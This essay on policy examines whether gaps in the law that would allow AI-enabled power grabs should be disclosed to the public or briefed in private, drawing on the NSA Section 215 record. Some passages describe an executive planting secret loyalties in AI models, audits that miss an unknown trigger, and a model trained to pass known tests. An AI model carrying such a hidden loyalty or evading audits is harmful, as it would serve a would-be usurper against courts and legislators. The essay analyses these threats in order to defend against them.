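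Wiblin added that the people who need access are those already powerful enough to check one another. A court, for example, can block an unlawful order, which an ordinary citizen cannot do even with a brilliant AI strategist.

Davidson was talking about AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to knowledge of a political vulnerability. If members of both parties, judges and officials in several departments all know about a gap, none of them can easily exploit it without the others recognising what is happening. It would be best to brief them together, because a judge who learns of the gap alone may not know whether anyone would support her if she raised the alarm. If senators from both parties were briefed with her, she would know whom to call.

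Information differs from access in two ways that make the proposal harder to copy. A company can watch how people use its AI and cut them off, but nobody can take back what 200 legislators have heard. Access to a strategic adviser is also useful in itself, while knowing about a legal gap does little lasting good until someone closes it. A bill needs roughly 270 of the 535 votes across the two chambers of Congress if everyone takes part, so with 200 members briefed, at least 70 others would have to support it without knowing the full reason for it. Legislators often follow colleagues who have studied a subject, although they may be less willing to when the bill limits a president from their own party.

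Private briefing is better suited to fixes that need no legislation, such as a stricter Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, because the person who finds the weakness may need to persuade only the officials in charge. If those officials later reversed the change, the public might not realise what protection it had lost.

### Who chooses the people briefed?

Whoever chooses which defenders to brief has a good deal of power. In the United States, the president sets the rules for classifying executive branch information, through executive orders. A president who wanted to keep a gap open could use those rules to limit the briefing to friends. If the choice is instead made by a private researcher or a campaign group such as ControlAI, which meets lawmakers to warn them about AI, the people choosing are unelected and may pick others who think as they do.

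In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) shows why the mix of people who know a secret matters as well as the number, since a few people from a different institution can change the outcome. He imagines a CIA plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. The CIA officers probably have similar backgrounds and aims, and their training taught them to keep secrets. If several Justice Department lawyers then learn of the plan, they may try to stop it, because their main duty is to enforce the law and the law forbids such killings.

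A good list of defenders to brief would include people from different institutions and parties. Pozen notes that each party in Congress has an incentive to expose the other's misconduct, which makes unjustified secrecy hard to maintain there. That incentive would discourage members from abusing what they learned in a briefing, but it would also tempt them to reveal it whenever doing so would embarrass the other party.

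### Briefing the person who is the threat

When security researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually warn its maker before they tell the public. This works because the maker normally wants to fix the flaw. It is less clear whom to warn about a gap in the limits on a president's power, because presidents help make the laws that are supposed to restrain them. Presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies are among the people most likely to attempt a power grab, but a sensible planner might also want to brief them, since they run the institutions that need protecting.

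A private briefing could help a usurper more than publication would. If a newspaper describes the gap in the law, he learns about it along with everyone who might resist him. If he attends a confidential briefing, he learns about the gap, finds out that the public is unaware of it, and sees who else knows.

Adding people to the list strengthens the checks among them but makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1% chance of being willing to exploit the gap, independently of the others. A list of ten then has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and a list of 200 about 87%. If the individual chance is only 0.1%, the figure for 200 people falls to about 18%. These figures overstate the danger because most legislators could do little with the information by themselves, though a general or a president could do much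 more.

Supporters of private briefing could respond by telling the people who can close the legal gap and leaving out those best able to exploit it. They would brief legislators and judges before generals, and the president last. The president would still find out once a bill appeared, but by then a majority might be ready to pass it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which again requires many informed or trusting members. Excluding officials would also deprive lawmakers of expertise, because the people who run the army know most about how its automated systems work.

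The same problem affects oversight of AI companies. 80,000 Hours warns that more government supervision could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials. Officials who learn how an executive might misuse an AI system also learn how they might misuse it themselves.

A small group of defenders is also an easy target. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a trusted body outside the normal chain of command might hold a switch that could shut down military AI during a coup, and said the switch would have to be very hard to tamper with. Wiblin agreed, saying that otherwise its holders would be the group that was "couped first". Likewise, if only five senators understood how a president could misuse the emergency laws, he would need to bribe, threaten or arrest only those five.

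### Telling the public that a secret exists

Pozen mainly discusses the distinction between deep and shallow secrets, which could make private briefing less objectionable. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders do not know to ask about it. It is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn the distinction for private disputes in 1988. An employee can ask what happened at her boss's closed meeting about her performance only if she knows the meeting took place.

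Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. A programme that the executive reveals to Congress and the courts but hides from the public is somewhere in the middle, as the mass collection of Americans' phone records was for years. Timing matters because people can influence a decision only if they hear about it before officials carry it out. Pozen finds shallow secrets much easier to defend than deep ones. He accepts that secrecy can keep plans and weaknesses from enemies and let officials debate more freely. But it can also silence dissent, leave mistakes uncorrected and help officials pursue their own interests, and these harms tend to grow as a secret becomes deeper.

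Under this approach, the government would tell the public that a danger exists but share the details only with people who can fix it. Consider a senator who has learned in a closed hearing that certain military drones would obey an order to surround the legislature. If she cannot discuss any of this, she cannot explain why she wants a new law, and her bill will probably fail for the reasons that advocates of openness give. But she could say that current rules do not require military AI to put the law before the president's orders, that members of both parties have seen the evidence, and that her bill would correct this. Voters could then ask their representatives whether they had attended the hearing, and would notice if the bill were dropped.

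Private briefing works less well for gaps in published law. In Pozen's example of the assassination plot, the details are in closed files, but he notes that even a vague public hint could let thousands of interested citizens pool what they know and work out the rest. A flaw in a statute is harder to hide because anyone can read the statute. If the senator announces that the emergency laws contain a dangerous gap, a plotter can ask an AI model to look for it, and he can learn where to look from the text of her bill. Secrecy could still protect her colleagues' work while they draft the bill, which may take weeks or months. It could last longer for unpublished facts, such as test results showing which unlawful orders a drone will obey.

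The public also needs to know enough for the secret to count as shallow, and officials may be tempted to treat very little knowledge as enough. Pozen discusses the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that their country was at war and kept military secrets, but this gave them no real warning, because hardly anyone would have guessed that those secrets included such experiments. Telling citizens that "AI poses challenges for democracy" would be just as unhelpful if their army was about to deploy drones that would obey the president over the courts. To give them fair notice, officials would have to say, before the drones entered service, that the problem concerned the army and the president's orders.

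## Two other views: argue on different grounds, or doubt that awareness matters

Supporters of openness and supporters of private briefing disagree about who needs to understand the danger, but both expect reform to begin with somebody understanding it. Some people doubt that so much explanation is necessary. Most of the safeguards have other benefits, so campaigners could argue for them in public without describing a coup. Some research on lawmaking also suggests that ignorance is seldom the main obstacle.

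### Campaigning without the word "coup"

At the end of his August 2025 interview on AXRP, Davidson recommended softer language. Being explicit about coups helps people think clearly, he said, but in many settings it sounds extreme. He would ask a company for "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its makers say it does and that nobody has tampered with it, rather than ask it to prevent secret loyalties. He would also talk about checks and balances, the rule of law and democratic robustness instead of warning about a president seizing power.

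He also hopes for a consensus across society, especially among the institutions that check a leader's power, on safeguards such as law-following AI and shared command of automated forces. A head of state who wanted to stage a coup would then face more resistance. Judges and legislators could support these safeguards without ever having thought about a coup.

Lawmakers can support a bill about tampering without accusing any president of plotting, so the bill is less likely to become a partisan fight. It can also attract people who disagree about which danger is greater. A defence analyst might support audits because China could corrupt a drone's software, and a civil liberties lawyer might support them because a future government could turn the drone on protesters. Forethought wants a nonpartisan coalition of AI safety advocates, constitutional lawyers, civil liberties groups and national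 security experts.

Most of the safeguards have several independent justifications. Davidson suggests that AI companies treat integrity as part of product quality and build systems that customers can trust even if they think the company's staff are dishonest. The armed forces may want that assurance before they buy. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' LessWrong post adds that audits required by governments to prevent coups could also help guard against AI systems that try to take over on their own. A legislator who finds an American coup absurd could therefore still vote for audits. She might add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass and which Forethought considers an easier route for new rules than separate legislation.

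These justifications are all true, so campaigners can emphasise them without lying, but emphasis can turn into concealment. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on why some ideas become law, describes a tactic called sequential attention, in which people advance a proposal in small steps so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the whole change. Campaigners who used this tactic to limit a president's powers would risk the same backlash that a leaked private briefing would cause.

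### Two versions of an audit law

Legislators draft and negotiate a bill with its stated purpose in mind, and judges may consult that purpose later. According to Signé, some researchers think that getting an issue onto the agenda produces only a commitment to act, and that bargaining then decides what the commitment means. A senator who is bargaining will give up whatever seems least important. If she thinks the bill is about Chinese hackers, she may trade away a clause that lets auditors read the chief executive's own instructions to the AI. If the clause survives but is worded vaguely, a judge may decide that Congress never meant it to cover the company's own managers.

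Suppose Congress is considering two bills, one on sabotage and one on misuse, that would each require audits of military AI for secret loyalties. Supporters of the sabotage bill say foreign agents might corrupt the army's systems, while supporters of the misuse bill say an American executive or official might also do so. The two bills would probably differ in their details.

| Question for the drafters | Sabotage bill | Misuse bill |
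|---|---|---|
| Whom do auditors suspect? | Foreign agents, hackers and employees working for them | Anyone who can change the model, including the chief executive and senior officials |
| Which systems do they examine? | The model that the army buys | That model and the AI systems that helped to build it |
| Which situations do they simulate? | War and foreign cyberattacks | Also a disputed election, or an order to surround the legislature |
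| Who runs the audit? | The Defense Department, with the company's help | Auditors independent of both |
| Who sees the results? | The Defense Department | Also members of both parties in Congress |

The executive in Davidson's scenario tells his company's research AI to make its successors secretly loyal to him. Auditors working under the sabotage bill would look for an intruder and find none, because the executive has the right to direct his company's research. The loyalty would reach the army through a chain of earlier models that nobody had told the auditors to examine.

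They might also run the wrong tests. Wiblin observed in the 80,000 Hours interview that testers who do not know what activates a hidden loyalty will find it very hard to detect. Auditors worried about foreign sabotage would simulate a naval battle, and would miss a loyalty that affected the drones' behaviour only when an American court ordered them to stand down. And if the company helped to design the tests, the executive could learn what they were and have the model trained to pass them.

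The sabotage bill also would not protect against an open loyalty. Davidson thinks current law may allow a manufacturer to openly supply robots that obey only the president. Such robots would work exactly as the manufacturer described, so they would pass any test of system integrity. The misuse bill would fail here too if it covered only secret loyalties. Its drafters would have to realise that the danger could come from the lawful commander, which is why Davidson's other phrases, about checks and balances, are also needed.

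The sabotage bill would still do some good. Davidson told AXRP that much of the security work at AI companies aims to stop thieves from copying a model, whereas guarding against secret loyalties requires stopping people from altering one. Fear of foreign sabotage is a good reason to add that protection. He also suggested that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place, where investigators could test them years later with better methods. An executive could then not destroy the evidence by deleting the model. The deposits would deter a plot inside a company whatever reason Congress gave for requiring them, but they would deter a president much less if his own Defense Department kept the copies.

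A drafter could close most of these gaps by telling auditors to look for hidden loyalty to any person, group or government, whoever put it there. The bill's supporters could defend that wording without mentioning a coup, but they would have to explain why it covers the chief executive and the president. "Foreign sabotage" does not explain that, though Davidson's line that "obviously no one should be able to do this" might. The softer campaign can therefore work if its supporters openly include domestic abuse among the dangers, but hiding this purpose is likely to produce a weaker law.

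### Kingdon's policy windows

Even a well-explained bill can fail because the timing is wrong. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published an influential account of how issues reach the US federal government's agenda. He described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve. In the policy stream, experts develop possible solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure groups and changes in the public mood.

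A proposal has a real chance only when the three streams come together, during what Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis or a change of government may open one. Policy entrepreneurs, people who work to promote a proposal, then try to connect their solution to the problem that has drawn attention. Most windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

Suppose legal scholars fully understand a gap in the emergency laws and have drafted a bill to close it, but the president's party controls both chambers of Congress and none of its leaders wants to fight him. Explaining the gap to another million voters may not change that. Two years later, the other party wins control of Congress and takes up the same bill, although nobody has learned anything new. The president can still veto it. Signé notes that later researchers added a separate decision stage to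 Kingdon's model, because vetoes and the number of seats each party holds defeat many proposals that have already reached the agenda.

Kingdon saw some use in early awareness. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a summary of Kingdon's work according to which entrepreneurs must begin "softening up" the political climate before a window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis write that attention can shift quickly in American politics, while solutions develop slowly as ideas circulate and people modify them. If so, experts, officials and legislative staff would most need to understand a political vulnerability in advance, and voters could learn about it later.

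Signé also reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which examined whether public attention to AI on social media influenced how much attention Congress paid to it. It did for AI in general and for AI's economic effects, but not for its ethical implications, even though legislators were becoming more interested in ethics overall. Congress might be just as unresponsive to a public campaign about AI and constitutional limits. However, Schiff measured attention rather than legislation, and the number of posts on a subject is a poor guide to how well voters understand it.

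### Why some disasters change the law

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the events that can open a policy window. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote his 1997 definition of a potential focusing event in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment.

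Such events don't always lead to reform. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes can do similar damage, but according to Mowl's summary of Birkland's findings for a university course, earthquake policy mainly aimed to limit damage from future earthquakes, while hurricane policy mainly provided relief to victims. Birkland attributed the difference to the broader and more cohesive coalition behind earthquake policy.

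MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book compare what earthquake and hurricane witnesses discussed in Congress. At hearings about a specific disaster, both groups mostly discussed relief. At other hearings, the earthquake witnesses turned to the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards, while the hurricane witnesses still discussed relief. People seem to have done much of the prevention work between disasters, when few voters were paying attention. The comparison covers only two kinds of disaster, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot prove that the coalition caused the difference.

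Public anger can matter too. According to Birkland's book, outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock that had lasted fourteen years. Legislators almost certainly knew about oil spills during those years, but the outrage made doing nothing politically riskier, as someone who doubts the value of awareness would expect. But Signé's summary of a later study by Birkland suggests that prior awareness matters somewhat. An event is more likely to lead to a change in policy if the public was already interested in the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to act.

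AI-enabled power grabs fit the definition of a focusing event poorly. After a successful one, there may be no free legislature left to learn from it. An elected leader who removes the checks on his power over ten years may never cause a sudden shock, and a secret loyalty may never be discovered. The most useful crisis would be a near miss, such as the discovery of a secret loyalty in drones already in service. Congress rewrote the Electoral Count Act after a failed attempt, the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But if reformers wait for a near miss, the first serious attempt may succeed.

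### Whose opinions predict policy?

A more pessimistic argument is that the government ignores ordinary voters even when they know what they want. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as representing the economic elite. They also recorded major interest groups' positions and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

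Bashir (2015) reproduces their main results. A larger number in this table means that adoption was more closely related to the group's preferences.

| Group | Analysed alone | Analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that policy seemed to follow the preferences of average citizens, but this relationship almost vanished once they accounted for wealthy people and organised interests. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. If so, anyone who wants a law against power grabs should persuade the other two groups, and a campaign to educate voters would largely waste its money.

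Critics reply that the data cannot support this conclusion, because average and affluent citizens want nearly the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences policy follows. The correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Gilens and Page tried to correct for errors in the surveys, which reduced the correlation to 0.78, but Bashir showed that this was still too high for their method to separate the groups' influence reliably. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, and in more than 20% of trials the method estimated average citizens' influence at practically zero.

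*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the affluent and middle-income groups were on the same side for 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The affluent had an advantage in getting new policies adopted, as the government adopted 37% of the changes that only they favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

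The most recent major criticism is by Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. He points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Such families are a poor stand-in for billionaires, whose influence the data cannot measure. Enns thinks the preferences of the income groups are too similar for anyone to tell whether policy follows one group or another. When he treated the public as a single group, policy was related at least as strongly to its preferences (an estimate of 3.11) as to those of business groups (2.37), though the difference was not statistically significant.

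These criticisms undermine the claim that voters are powerless, but they do not prove that voters have much influence. Business groups still have influence in Enns's analysis, and AI companies and defence contractors would have strong opinions about compulsory audits. Bashir also notes that even when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it only 47% of the time. The figure was 52% for changes with that much support among affluent Americans, so the obstacle seems to be the difficulty of changing anything.

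For laws against power grabs, the dispute about income may matter less than it appears, since rich and middle-income Americans would presumably both oppose a dictatorship. The data also exclude the case that advocates of openness care about most, a loophole that the public hasn't noticed. Branham and colleagues observe that pollsters ask about policies that are already prominent, so Gilens and Page studied what happens to proposals after they attract attention. Their results therefore can't show whether an obscure flaw is more likely to be repaired once the public hears about it.

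### Who is ready when a window opens?

Someone who favours raising awareness early can accept that windows are rare and most bills fail. If a window stays open for only a few weeks, whoever has a proposal ready has a large advantage. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's remark that successful entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". It adds that policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable solution.

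Forethought applies this lesson to AI. It expects crises and scandals to create openings for legislation, and wants proposals ready for them. It also thinks that if the US government runs a project to build advanced AI, officials will probably design it during a crisis and use whatever plan already exists. Forethought wants that plan to divide control among several parties, require outside audits and include an expiry date.

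People who want more power can prepare for a crisis too. Petridou and colleagues cite an account of how President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney used the political climate after the September 2001 attacks to argue for war with Iraq. The results included the invasion and a new legal definition of torture.

Suppose hackers take over several army drones and fire on a crowd. One senator proposes requiring several officials to approve any major order to automated forces. The president proposes putting every drone under his office's direct control, so that nobody can hijack one again. Both plans are presented as ways to restore control, and a frightened public might prefer the president's because it is simpler. Legislators with a week to decide would have little time to learn why his plan is dangerous, and voters who had never heard of the danger would be unlikely to punish them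 for choosing it.

The case for preparing experts is stronger than the case for preparing the public. Forethought gives the example of the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. The federation supported the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. Hardly any voters had known about the bomb before August 1945, so they could not have been prepared for the debate. The scientists already understood the weapon and could explain it. Forethought does not say how much their support contributed to the law.

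Congress also had about a year to pass that act, and nobody was using the bomb to threaten Congress. In a crisis over automated forces, legislators might have only days to act, and the person they needed to restrain might command the forces outside their building. They would depend on existing laws and on soldiers, officials and voters recognising what was happening.

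## Whether privately briefed legislators act

Between 2006 and 2013 the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, under a law whose wording did not seem to allow it. Officials told some members of Congress in private, and Congress renewed the law twice. A leak made the program public in June 2013, and Congress banned the practice two years later. Nobody was trying to seize power, but officials relied on a reading of a public statute that few people knew about, and hardly anyone except a few briefed legislators could object. Someone who had privately learned of a political vulnerability would be in much the same position as those officials.

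### A secret reading of a public law

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act soon after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215 lets the FBI obtain a business's records if they are relevant to an investigation. In March 2011 a Justice Department official told Congress that the section covered records such as hotel, car-rental and credit card records, according to *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a news report from that May. Most readers of the law would have expected it to be used in roughly this way, with agents asking a court for records about a person they suspect.

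The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Section 215 very differently. The agency had collected Americans' phone records in bulk since late 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, to approve the collection under Section 215. The court agreed and renewed its order about every 90 days.

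The fullest official account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency. The Board found that the orders required certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their calling records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said, and the NSA kept them for five years. Until August 2013, the court had not written an opinion explaining how Section 215 allowed this.

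*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) notes that journalists had reported bulk collection, and people had gone to court over it, well before the leak. But the government had not confirmed those reports, and the public did not know that the government was relying on Section 215.

### Who could read the briefing papers

The executive branch had to keep asking Congress to renew Section 215, which would otherwise expire. By December 2008 the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers had received the court's original order and the government's application for it, but other members could read neither document.

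In December 2009 the Department of Justice (2009) sent the House Intelligence Committee a five-page paper about the programme and a similar programme for email. The department wanted every member to have access to the paper, as "an effective way to inform the legislative debate". Members had to go to the committee's secure offices during a limited period and read it in front of committee staff. They could not copy it or take their notes away. The Department of Justice (2011) offered an updated version on the same terms.

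A member who made the trip would have learned the main fact, that the orders covered substantially all the calls the companies handled, including calls within the United States. She would also have read the argument for the programme, which cited calls that one of the hijackers made from San Diego to a safe house in Yemen before the 2001 attacks. The NSA listened to those calls without realising that he was in the United States.

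The Board later listed what she would not have learned from the paper. It contained no legal analysis, so she could not judge whether Section 215 really permitted the collection. It included the rule that analysts needed a reasonable suspicion about a number before searching for it, but omitted that one search could open the calling records of everyone within two steps of that number, usually thousands of people. It disclosed technical problems, but not that the court had concluded in 2009 that the NSA's systems were never adequately designed to follow its rules.

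She also could not easily get help. Senators' and representatives' personal staff could not obtain the necessary clearance, and she could not ask a law professor or a civil liberties group. She could question executive branch officials, but they wanted her to vote for renewal. A briefing like this depends heavily on the honesty of whoever holds the secret, which is a serious weakness if the holder also poses the danger.

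Legislators also had little time to read the paper. The letters from committee leaders inviting their colleagues to see it were dated 23 February 2010 in the Senate and 24 February in the House. The Senate passed a one-year extension on 24 February, and the House passed it on 25 February. Roll Call's *In 2010, the Senate Debated the Patriot Act for 20 Seconds* (2013) describes senators putting the extension into an unrelated bill about doctors' Medicare fees and approving it by voice vote, which doesn't record who was in favour. The Congressional Record (2010) shows the House taking up the same Medicare bill the next day.

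In 2011 the Senate committee again invited all senators to read the paper, but the House committee did not make it available to all representatives. The 93 members first elected in 2010 had not been in Congress when the earlier version was available. The national security blog emptywheel calculated in *65 2010 House Freshmen Re-Authorized PATRIOT with No Notice of Section 215* (2013) that 65 of them voted for a four-year extension that May without having had the chance to read either paper. The House passed it by 250 votes to 153, so 49 switched votes would have defeated it. The post concedes that many of the 65 would have voted the same way anyway. A later emptywheel post includes the House committee's reply that members had many opportunities to get answers from the committee and the NSA.

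Some newcomers did object to being left uninformed. In February 2011 House leaders tried to pass a shorter extension under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, but fell seven votes short. The Daily Signal cites a Politico report that eight of the 26 Republicans who voted no were newcomers who felt "completely uninformed". The revolt achieved little, because six days later the House passed the extension under its ordinary rules by 275 votes to 144, as *House of Representatives Extends Expiring PATRIOT Act Provisions* (2011) records.

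The members who knew most did not stop the programme either. The Senate Judiciary Committee had seen the court's order when it considered changes to Section 215 in 2009 and 2011. Both times it wrote that the changes were not intended to restrict anything the court had approved. Its members may have thought the programme was worth having. If so, the briefing did inform them, and they made a choice their voters could not see.

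### Warnings without facts

Two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, thought the government was misinterpreting the Patriot Act. They could say this publicly but could not reveal the interpretation. In a speech on 26 May 2011, published by his office as *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), Wyden predicted that when Americans found out how the government interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He also said that many of his colleagues had not read the version of the Patriot Act that mattered, meaning the law as the government interpreted it.

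He accepted that intelligence agencies must keep their methods secret, but thought the law itself should always be public. He also reminded the Senate of Project SHAMROCK, under which the NSA and its predecessor had read Americans' telegrams for about thirty years. A Senate committee revealed the project in 1975, against the Ford administration's wishes, because it believed that a law to control the NSA would need public support. Congress passed that law in 1978.

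Wyden and Udall did not go as far as that committee. Their amendment, which Senator Ron Wyden's office described in *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law* (2011), would have required the attorney general to publish the official interpretation of the Patriot Act without describing any particular programme. emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011) pointed out that the text mentioned a secret report the intelligence committees had received that February. In Pozen's terms, the senators were trying to turn a deep secret into a shallow one.

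Outsiders nearly worked out the rest. *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says* quotes one who had concluded that it was "some kind of bulk collection", probably of internet or communication records. Udall himself had complained about access to data such as "a cellphone company's phone records". But the Justice Department would not comment, so a senator who doubted the guess could safely ignore it.

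The amendment never came to a vote. The extension was now part of a small-business bill, and the Congressional Record transcript, *Small Business Additional Temporary Extension Act of 2011* (2011), shows the Senate voting 79–18 to end debate. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, agreed that the two senators had raised a serious point and promised a committee hearing. Wyden withdrew the amendment, and the Senate passed the four-year extension 72–23 the same day. That September the two senators warned the attorney general that Americans would "eventually and inevitably" discover the gap between the law's public and secret meanings, according to Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011).

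In March 2013 Wyden tried another approach, asking James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue but did not tell the public. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the Senate can punish a member who reveals classified information, and Wyden would probably have lost his committee seat.

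The two senators may have had more success with the NSA's other bulk programme, which recorded who emailed whom. They later said they spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that it was useful, and that officials could not provide any. The government decided that December not to renew it, though officials gave operational reasons for the decision. If the senators were right that they influenced the decision, private briefing succeeded in this case. It required two persistent legislators and a change of mind inside the executive branch, but no votes from colleagues who did not know what they were voting on.

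### After the leak

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian revealed the phone-records programme, using documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. A week later thirteen senators from both parties asked the Board for an unclassified report. The Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* (2013) describes a series of bills to narrow Section 215 and publish more of the secret court's opinions.

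The day after the leak, Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, wrote to the attorney general that he was extremely disturbed by how the government had interpreted the act. He sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which had held the court's order for years, so access to a secret evidently did not guarantee that a legislator understood it.

On 24 July, seven weeks after the leak, the House voted on an amendment to a defence spending bill that would have stopped the NSA from using Section 215 to collect the records of people who were not under investigation. The White House opposed the amendment, and it failed by 205 votes to 217. It would have passed if seven of its opponents had voted for it instead.

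One of its two sponsors, the Democrat John Conyers, had known about the programme for years. *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*, a list from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes a December 2009 letter telling him about the plan to show members the secret paper. Two months later, as chairman of the Judiciary Committee, he brought the one-year extension to the House floor. His opinion may not have changed much by 2013, since he had introduced a bill to tighten Section 215 in 2009. By then, however, he could tell other members what they would be voting to stop.

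In January 2014 the Board concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Members of Congress who read the 2011 paper had been told that no other tool offered an equivalent capability. Three of the five Board members wanted the programme to end. According to the Board's later account, the other two did not want to stop it before an adequate alternative was ready.

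A first version of the USA FREEDOM Act passed the House in May 2014 but failed in the Senate that November. Congress passed another version in June 2015, and President Obama signed it the same day. It banned bulk collection under Section 215. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term such as a phone number. The act also required the government to publish the secret court's important decisions, at least in summary, and provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that campaigned against the programme, describes the act as a response to public outcry.

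| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2010 | Senate | Extend Section 215 by one year | Voice vote | Voice vote |
| 25 February 2010 | House | Extend Section 215 by one year | 315 | 97 |
| 14 February 2011 | House | Extend it to December 2011 | 275 | 144 |
| 26 May 2011 | Senate | Extend it by four years | 72 | 23 |
| 26 May 2011 | House | Extend it by four years | 250 | 153 |
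| **5 June 2013** | | **The Guardian reveals the programme** | | |
| 24 July 2013 | House | Stop bulk collection | 205 | 217 |
| 22 May 2014 | House | Pass the first USA FREEDOM Act | 303 | 121 |
| 18 November 2014 | Senate | Begin debate on a Senate version (60 votes needed) | 58 | 42 |
| 13 May 2015 | House | Pass the final USA FREEDOM Act | 338 | 88 |
| 2 June 2015 | Senate | Pass the final USA FREEDOM Act | 67 | 32 |

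The repair time, meaning the time from when someone discovers a weakness in the law to when a legal change closes it, depends on whose discovery counts. It was almost exactly two years counting from the leak, but about six and a half years counting from when all four committees had the court's order.

### What the comparison leaves open

Public understanding may not fully explain why Congress acted, because the leak also created pressure that had little to do with American voters. Snowden's documents covered much more than telephone records, including the collection of foreigners' emails from American internet companies. Those companies feared losing customers abroad and lobbied together for reform, and foreign governments protested. A leak about Section 215 alone might have produced a weaker response.

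Other things had changed by 2015. Two congressional elections had taken place since the 2011 renewal, and a federal appeals court had ruled the collection unlawful six days before the House passed the final bill. Section 215 was also about to expire, so supporters of surveillance needed a bill to keep any of it. But the deadline cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress faced similar deadlines in 2010 and 2011 and simply renewed the law.

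The president also changed his position. His administration opposed the July 2013 amendment, but in 2014 he proposed ending bulk collection, and the Justice Department and the intelligence director supported a Senate bill to do so. Publicity probably helped change his mind, but Congress never had to override an unwilling president. A president may give up a surveillance programme of doubtful value once it becomes embarrassing, but one who hoped to stay in office illegally would have far more reason to fight a law that would stop him.

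The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against relying on private briefing than for the power of public understanding. The briefed committees had the court's order for more than four years, and two determined senators could not even get a vote on publishing the government's reading of the law. Within weeks of the programme becoming public, a proposal to end it almost passed. One case cannot show how much of that came from understanding and how much from anger or commercial pressure.

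### When the executive wants a new law

Congress can act quickly on secret information. In 2007 a judge of the same secret court ruled, in effect, that the NSA needed a warrant to intercept some calls and emails between foreigners that passed through equipment in the United States. Administration officials told Congress that the agency was losing valuable intelligence and pressed for a new law before the August recess.

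The resulting Protect America Act let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve, for up to a year, surveillance of people they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a court order for each person. The Senate passed it 60–28 on 3 August and the House 227–183 on 4 August, though most members had never read the ruling that made the law seem urgent. President Bush signed it on 5 August. Democrats controlled both chambers and most of them voted against it, but 41 House Democrats gave the president the votes he needed.

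These cases suggest that private briefing works mainly for what the executive wants. In 2007 the executive wanted a new power and got it within days, and in 2010 and 2011 it wanted an old one renewed and got that too. The executive also controls classification, so it can release the parts of a secret that help its case. In 2007 officials could talk publicly about lost intelligence, and the House Republican leader mentioned the court ruling on television. Wyden had no similar way to support his warnings.

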